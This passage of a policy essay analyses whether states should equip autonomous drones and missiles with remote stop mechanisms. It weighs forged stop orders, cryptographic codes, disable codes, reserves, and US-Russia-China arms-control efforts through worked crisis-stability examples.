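In the table, the chance of war is the same with or without a stop mechanism, but a force that its owner cannot stop may make a rival more nervous. If A's drones open fire by mistake and A can call them off, B has some reason to wait a few minutes to see whether the firing ends, but it has little reason to wait if it knows that A has no stop order. A small effect would be enough to change A's decision. Suppose that A would lose 1,000 in a war even with its force intact. If removing the mechanism raised the yearly chance of war from 1 to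 1.1 percent, A would lose an extra 1 a year, more than the 0.7 it gained from the removal.

Evidence that rivals would react this way is mixed. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version he keeps the final decision, and in the other a computer launches automatically. Members of the public in the first experiment rated the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 percentage points higher in the computer version. But they did not see Russia as significantly more threatening, and they were no more willing to raise military spending. Among 117 members of Parliament, automation made no significant difference even to the perceived risk of accident.

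An explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed the public so much that automation could add little. The respondents were also judging a machine that could start a nuclear attack, which raises a different worry from conventional drones that nobody can call off. Still, the results suggest that A and B should not assume a rival will be alarmed, particularly its politicians.

### How removal could steady a crisis

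Removing A's mechanism also denies B a target worth attacking, which could matter more than all the drawbacks above. In the worked example, A and B could each disable the other nine times in ten, and each would strike first if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 0.21. Suppose both capabilities depend on forged stop orders, and A removes its mechanism while B keeps its own. B could then disable A only one time in five, by other means.

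A's threshold rises to 0.55, because A now loses much less by waiting. B's threshold rises to 0.58, even though A can disable B as easily as before, because B can now expect little from going first. So A can weaken both sides' incentive to strike first without a treaty or any concession from B. If this lowered the yearly chance of war by even a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit to A would again be 1 a year, this time in favor of removal.

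Removing A's stop mechanism changes B's threshold only if B knows about it. If B believes that its exploit still works, it will be as tempted to strike first as before, and it will discover its mistake only after starting a war. A could announce the removal, but a government that had kept its stop mechanism would have good reason to make the same announcement. B might find its own spying more convincing, if the access it had been relying on suddenly no longer reached a stop mechanism.

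Supporters of automated nuclear retaliation make a related argument. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need its own version of Dead Hand, so that no enemy could hope to prevent retaliation by destroying the American command system. Nearly all other scholars, including those who are fairly optimistic about AI, think that removing people from the decision to use nuclear weapons is too dangerous. Leaving out a stop mechanism is a smaller step, since people may still decide when to launch.

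Leaving out a stop mechanism may even make leaders decide more carefully. Frankel considered the objection that a president who could abort missiles in flight might "play chicken" with them, launching in the hope that the other side would give way in time. He thought forty years of nuclear history made this unrealistic. Such a gamble is easier to imagine with drones. A might send a hundred of them toward B's ships, planning to call them back at the last minute, and then find that B was jamming the link. If the drones had no stop order, A's leaders would know that sending them meant attacking.

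How much A gives up by removing the stop mechanism depends on when its weapons begin to act by themselves. A missile does nothing until an officer fires it, so A needs a way to stop it only during its few minutes of flight. Removing the mechanism from the missile therefore deprives B of a target, and A loses little. But a drone that has been circling the island since morning, free to attack whatever it recognizes as hostile, could start a war at any moment without a further decision by A. Without the mechanism, A would have no way to call off the drone and would have to wait for it to run out of fuel.

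## Keeping a stop mechanism without rewarding a first strike

A has several options between drones that B might halt and drones that nobody can halt. A can judge each design by how much an attacker could still gain by abusing the stop mechanism, whether the owner could still stop its own weapons, and whether either side would have a new reason to hurry in a crisis.

### Codes that are hard to guess or steal

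In 1990 Frankel worked out a detailed design for destroying nuclear missiles after launch. Sensors would report every launch to a control center. If a launch was unauthorized, officials with the authority to order launches would decide whether to abort it. If they decided to, satellites would relay a coded signal to the missile. The equipment was conventional even then, and he calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be powerful enough. It was harder to answer Strategic Air Command's reason for refusing command destruct, the fear that an enemy would send the signal.

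In Frankel's design, the signal is a random number, which the missile compares with a copy stored inside it. Codebreakers who intercept an encrypted order such as "destroy the weapon" can use its meaning to attack later messages, but they can't use one random number to predict the next. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the missile accepts only 100 attempts, an enemy has about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. The owner would also replace the codes periodically and could vary the times and frequencies at which the missile receives signals.

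A limit on attempts suits a missile that accepts codes for a few minutes, but A's drones have to accept them all day. If the drones stopped accepting codes after 100 wrong ones, B could send 100 wrong codes on purpose and leave A unable to halt them. A would do better to use a longer code and allow unlimited attempts. B could not realistically guess a 128-digit code, however long it tried.

Theft is harder to rule out, and Frankel grants that nothing can eliminate the risk of espionage. He suggests keeping the codes in separate centers that each control part of the arsenal, or splitting each code so that a thief needs pieces from several centers. The system could also require only some of the pieces, say four out of five, so that it still works if an attack destroys one center. Suppose B has an independent 30 percent chance of penetrating each of A's centers, and each center has a 10 percent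 chance of being out of contact when A needs it.

| What it takes to send the stop order | B can forge it | A can send it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole code, held at one center | 30% | 90% |
| Any 3 of 5 pieces | 16% | 99% |
| Any 4 of 5 pieces | 3% | 92% |
| All 5 pieces | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring four pieces out of five is much safer and slightly more reliable than relying on one center. But it takes longer, because four centers have to act before the force halts. By then, two swarms that mistook sun glint for a rocket may have destroyed each other. The figures also hold only if the five centers share no flaw.

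### Switching the stop off for good

Frankel's last safeguard is a "disable code". The destruct system stays on in peacetime and during a crisis, when he thinks an unauthorized launch is more likely. Once leaders have irrevocably decided to attack, they can send the disable code, and the missile then ignores even a genuine destruct signal. Nobody can switch the system back on remotely, so an enemy who had stolen the destruct codes could no longer use them. Frankel sees no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" left for rejecting such controls on national security grounds.

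That conclusion is too strong. The disable code protects against stolen codes, but an enemy who has tampered with the receiver may not need a code. Allen and Levin, who revived the idea of a destruct system in 2024, acknowledge that it depends on electronics that nobody has tampered with. They think officials have "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can now protect a missile. They propose a secure one-way radio link, with codes that technicians set immediately before launch so that a spy would have very little time to steal them. They want the Pentagon to include this link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman.

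Both advantages are smaller for drones. The chips in American nuclear weapons come mainly from a government laboratory with strong physical security, whereas A may buy thousands of cheap drones with commercial parts. And a drone that takes off at dawn carries the same code all day unless A sends it a new one by radio.

The disable code is also much better suited to a missile than to a patrolling drone. A missile needs protection from a false destruct signal only in flight, and its owner decides when to launch it. A's drones are already in the air and may have to respond to an attack by B. A will not have sent the code by then, because it has not decided on war. The code therefore protects A's drones only if A attacks first.

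A disable code gives A more reason to strike first, because without one B could also use a forged order to stop drones that A had sent to attack. In the worked example, with each side able to disable the other nine times in ten, A loses 2.4 by striking needlessly and 9 by waiting when B attacks. If striking first spared A only half of the loss of 9, A's threshold for striking would be 2.4/(2.4 + 4.5), or 0.35. If a disable code let A avoid the whole loss, the threshold would fall to 2.4/(2.4 + 9), or 0.21.

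B would also have a reason to hurry, because its access becomes worthless once A sends the code. If B were certain that A would send the code before any war began, its threshold for striking would be 16 percent, the figure calculated earlier for access that is certain to close.

Sending the code may look like preparation for an attack, since under Frankel's rule it follows an irrevocable decision. Even if A sent it only because it suspected an intruder, B could not tell. Once the code had reached every drone, B would have much less to gain from striking. The danger is greatest after B learns that the code is coming and before the last drone receives it, so A should send it to the whole force at once.

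A could avoid this problem by programming the drones to ignore stop orders once they came under fire. But a drone that mistook sun glint for a rocket would then also ignore A's order to stop shooting.

The disable code's irreversibility hardly matters after a nuclear launch, because the missile's flight ends within about half an hour, but A's drones could stay in the air for hours. If the two governments settled the crisis by telephone ten minutes after A sent the code, A could not halt its drones until they landed.

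### Smaller and shorter halts

A can also limit how much a forged order achieves by restricting each stop order to one area, so that a forged order for the waters east of the island leaves the drones to the west flying. But a software fault may affect drones in every area, and A would then have to send several orders. A drone crossing from one area to another might miss both areas' orders. A could also program its drones never to fire outside a fixed zone. That limit needs no order, so B can't trigger it by forging one, although false navigation signals might mislead a drone about its position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think such a boundary may be relatively easy to protect from deception and to agree on with a rival, because the weapon only has to establish where it is.

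A time limit on each halt works well against a forged order. Suppose again that B's first missiles arrive after 10 minutes and then destroy 20 drones a minute. If every halt ends after 20 minutes, B destroys about 200 drones instead of the 900 it wants. Extending the halt must require a fresh code from a different center, or B will extend it too. But drones with a real fault also restart after 20 minutes unless A's extension reaches them, which it won't if the link has failed.

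Dividing the force into ten groups, each with its own halt channel, cut B's chance of stopping 900 drones from 50 percent to about 1 percent in the earlier calculation, but it also makes it harder for A to stop everything. If each stop order has a 95 percent chance of getting through, A has a 95 percent chance of stopping every drone with one order for the whole force, but only a 60 percent chance with ten. The average number of drones still flying is 50 in both cases, so the division is a small disadvantage if A mainly wants to limit the harm from a fault. It is a larger disadvantage in a ceasefire, which 100 stray drones could break. If A can send every order twice, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the chance of stopping all ten groups rises to about 98 percent.

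### Reserves and restarts

A reserve outside the halt channel can still be controllable. It could consist of crewed ships, or of missiles that do nothing until an officer fires them. Neither would keep fighting by itself after a ceasefire, so leaving them out of the channel gives up only a little control. Long-endurance drones that find their own targets would be the worst choice, because they could keep attacking after a ceasefire.

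A modest reserve can greatly raise the threshold for striking first. Suppose both sides in the worked example keep one, which makes a successful disabling strike worth −2 to the attacker instead of 4, and −16 to the victim instead of −20. If each side can still disable the rest of the other's force nine times in ten, the threshold rises from 0.21 to 0.59. A reserve may also make governments less inclined to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects that militaries will be most likely to consider fully automating their early warning if they fear a strike could cut off their leadership, though he doubts that many would do it.

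A fast restart would also make a forged halt less useful. If A's force could recover within ten minutes, B's first missiles would arrive just as the drones began moving again. The restart order would need its own codes and route to the drones, because A could not trust a channel that B had just used. But after a genuine fault, a fast restart could put defective drones back into action before anyone had found the cause. B would also find a halt less reassuring if A could reverse it so quickly.

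Frankel faced a similar problem with missiles. The cheapest method would be a signal that disarmed the warhead, but the country under threat would still see a missile approaching and might retaliate. He wanted that country to see proof that the warhead was gone, but he worried that the sender could fake an ordinary explosion. The most convincing proof would be a very small nuclear explosion in space, which satellites could confirm by its X-rays.

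His suggestion for cruise missiles is easier to apply to A's drones. On receiving the signal, the missile could turn toward an uninhabited area, climb until the other side could see it more easily, and broadcast its change of course. If A's drones did this, B could watch them leave, and A could still use them later. But if B had forged the order, the drones would climb into view of B's missiles, so making a halt more convincing also makes it more useful to an enemy who can trigger it.

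### Weapons that act on evidence

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it might do with much more powerful AI. Two of their most speculative mechanisms depend on evidence of an attack rather than on an order. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, so its owner can't use it to strike first. Automatic degradation shuts down some of a country's key assets if there is credible evidence that the country struck first. Their toy example is a switch that cuts off power to crucial military data centers.

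To keep A's active shields locked during an attack, B must hide the signs that it is attacking, whereas to trigger automatic degradation it must produce false evidence that A has attacked. Patell and Guest suggest that hiding a signal may be easier than faking one, because jamming is often enough to hide it, while faking one may require a forged message that passes the system's checks. With physical sensors such as radar, the reverse may be true, since creating a false reading could be easier than hiding every trace of a real attack.

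The same distinction applies to ordinary stop mechanisms. If A's drones halt when they receive an order, B has to forge that order to stop them, but if they fly only while they keep receiving permission, B can stop them by jamming the signal. The second design lets A stop its force very reliably, because A only has to stop transmitting, but it also makes the force much easier for B to stop.

An active shield could remove fear as a reason for B to strike first. If A had only active shields, and B believed this, B would lose nothing by waiting. But B could still attack to take the island. If B began by sending a forged stop order, the shields might not recognize it as an attack, because it causes no explosion, and they might already have halted when the first missiles landed.

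According to Patell and Guest, active shields would have to make up a large part of their owner's arsenal, and rivals would need to check that the owner had not removed the constraints or built replacements without them. Negotiators would struggle to define an attack, since each side would favor criteria it secretly knew how to fool.

Automatic degradation looks worse for A, because B could disarm A by framing it for an attack. The closest precedent Patell and Guest find is a 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear program, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious noncompliance unless the Council voted otherwise. A similar override could prevent a disastrous response to a false alarm, but it might also let a government that really had struck first cancel its own punishment. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to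 accept such limits today.

### Promises not to interfere

Governments could also promise not to interfere with each other's command systems. The United States and the Soviet Union made a limited version of this promise in the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), published in the United Nations Treaty Series. Each side must take measures to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command and control networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. Interference includes anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the signals through which a military controls its people and equipment. If A and B had such an agreement, it would probably forbid a forged stop order that made drones crash into the sea.

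The obligation applies only in peacetime, and only when the two sides' forces are operating near each other, so it would hardly restrain a programmer in B's capital who planted code and left it dormant. But forces that detect interference may tell the other side, which must stop it quickly if it finds that its own activities are the cause. This provision would be useful around the island, because if 200 of A's drones fell silent, A would have an agreed way to ask B about it before firing. The agreement was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, though either side can withdraw on six months' notice.

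Later proposals focus on nuclear command systems. In 2014 Richard Danzig of the Center for a New American Security proposed that the United States, Russia and China firmly commit not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) describes a later op-ed that made a similar case and suggested that real trust might save the three countries the cost of extensively modernizing their nuclear defenses. Iore (2025), in *Attacking the Brain*, proposes a treaty to protect every part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including ground radars, satellites, computer networks and key staff. He considers a binding treaty impossible for now because the countries distrust each other, and suggests starting with hotlines and unilateral steps.

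The most detailed proposals came from American and Russian experts who met between 2019 and 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, recommends in *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) that the United States and Russia stay out of each other's nuclear weapons and command systems, even for espionage. Either country could begin alone with a "non-targeting pledge". NTI also wants any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent to require approval from the officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons. It warns that reliable verification "may be very difficult, or even impossible".

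NTI includes espionage because a victim can easily mistake it for preparation for an attack, and argues that neither country would lose much by giving up the intelligence it gains from spying. The second claim is doubtful in the island crisis, where spying might reassure B about A's plans.

Partial compliance could also make each discovery more alarming. Suppose that of every ten intrusions A discovers, eight are for spying and two are preparations for an attack. Each discovery then means a 20 percent chance of attack, just below the 21 percent at which A would strike first in the worked example. Now suppose a pledge stops six of the eight spying intrusions but neither of the preparations. A discovers only four intrusions, but each means a 50 percent chance of attack, which is enough for A to strike first.

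The approval rule avoids this problem, and a government can adopt it without trusting anyone. If B's head of government had to approve every operation against A's halt channel, an ambitious cyber commander could not start a crisis without the leader's knowledge. A could not check that B followed the rule, but B would have its own reasons to follow it.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

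Formal arms control has weakened. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. That year's review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty also ended without consensus. But the center thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear issues.

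There are a few signs of this. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. They urged both governments to prepare for such cases (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). AI was also on the agenda when Xi visited the White House that month (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

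The leaders of China, Russia and the United States then met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to *Россия, Китай и США договорились вести диалог о снижении ядерных рисков*, a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. The Arms Control Association also covers the plan in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A pledge on command systems would be a natural topic for these talks.

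Diplomacy on automated conventional weapons has produced less. At UN talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any country can block a deal because the talks run by consensus. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this agreement. Apart from the narrow 1989 agreement, no public commitment appears to protect the channels used to order conventional forces to stop.

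Horowitz has suggested that militaries share information about their deployments of AI-enabled systems through an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such an agreement might make A less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack, though it would not stop B from planting code in A's halt channel.

### Whether states can bargain away secret access

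Skeptics doubt that any promise could cover secret access. A volume on cyberattack from the US National Academies gives the usual objection to such agreements, that without adequate verification an adversary is likely to cheat and leave the United States at a disadvantage. Inspectors can count missiles, but B can copy an exploit and keep it on a single laptop. If B surrendered one exploit, A would not know whether B had kept another. The cyber commitment problem makes a trade harder still, because A could close the access as soon as B showed what it was offering to give up.

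Some governments also want to keep these options. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reported that senior American officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems as part of missile defense. A pledge not to interfere with command systems would rule out some of the methods the United States has been exploring, most recently for Golden Dome.

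The skeptics are probably right about exploits, but two states might still agree to keep their stop mechanisms. Frankel thought this was a promising area for cooperation because each side benefits if the other can destroy its own stray missiles. He suggested that the superpowers share the satellites and launch costs, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package. An agreement to keep stop mechanisms would also get A and B out of the prisoner's dilemma in which both remove them, if each could check that the other complied.

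That is easier to check than a promise not to hack. Once a year, A could invite B's officers to choose 50 drones from a patrol and watch A order them home. Frankel's random codes would make this fairly safe, because B could record the signal but would learn nothing about the next code. A could still remove the mechanism the next day, so the demonstration would prove only that A had it at the time.

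B might also suspect A's motives for wanting B to keep a stop mechanism, because A would benefit from being able to call off B's drones itself. Each demonstration would confirm to B that A still had a halt channel worth attacking, so A should divide the channel and set up a reserve before holding one.
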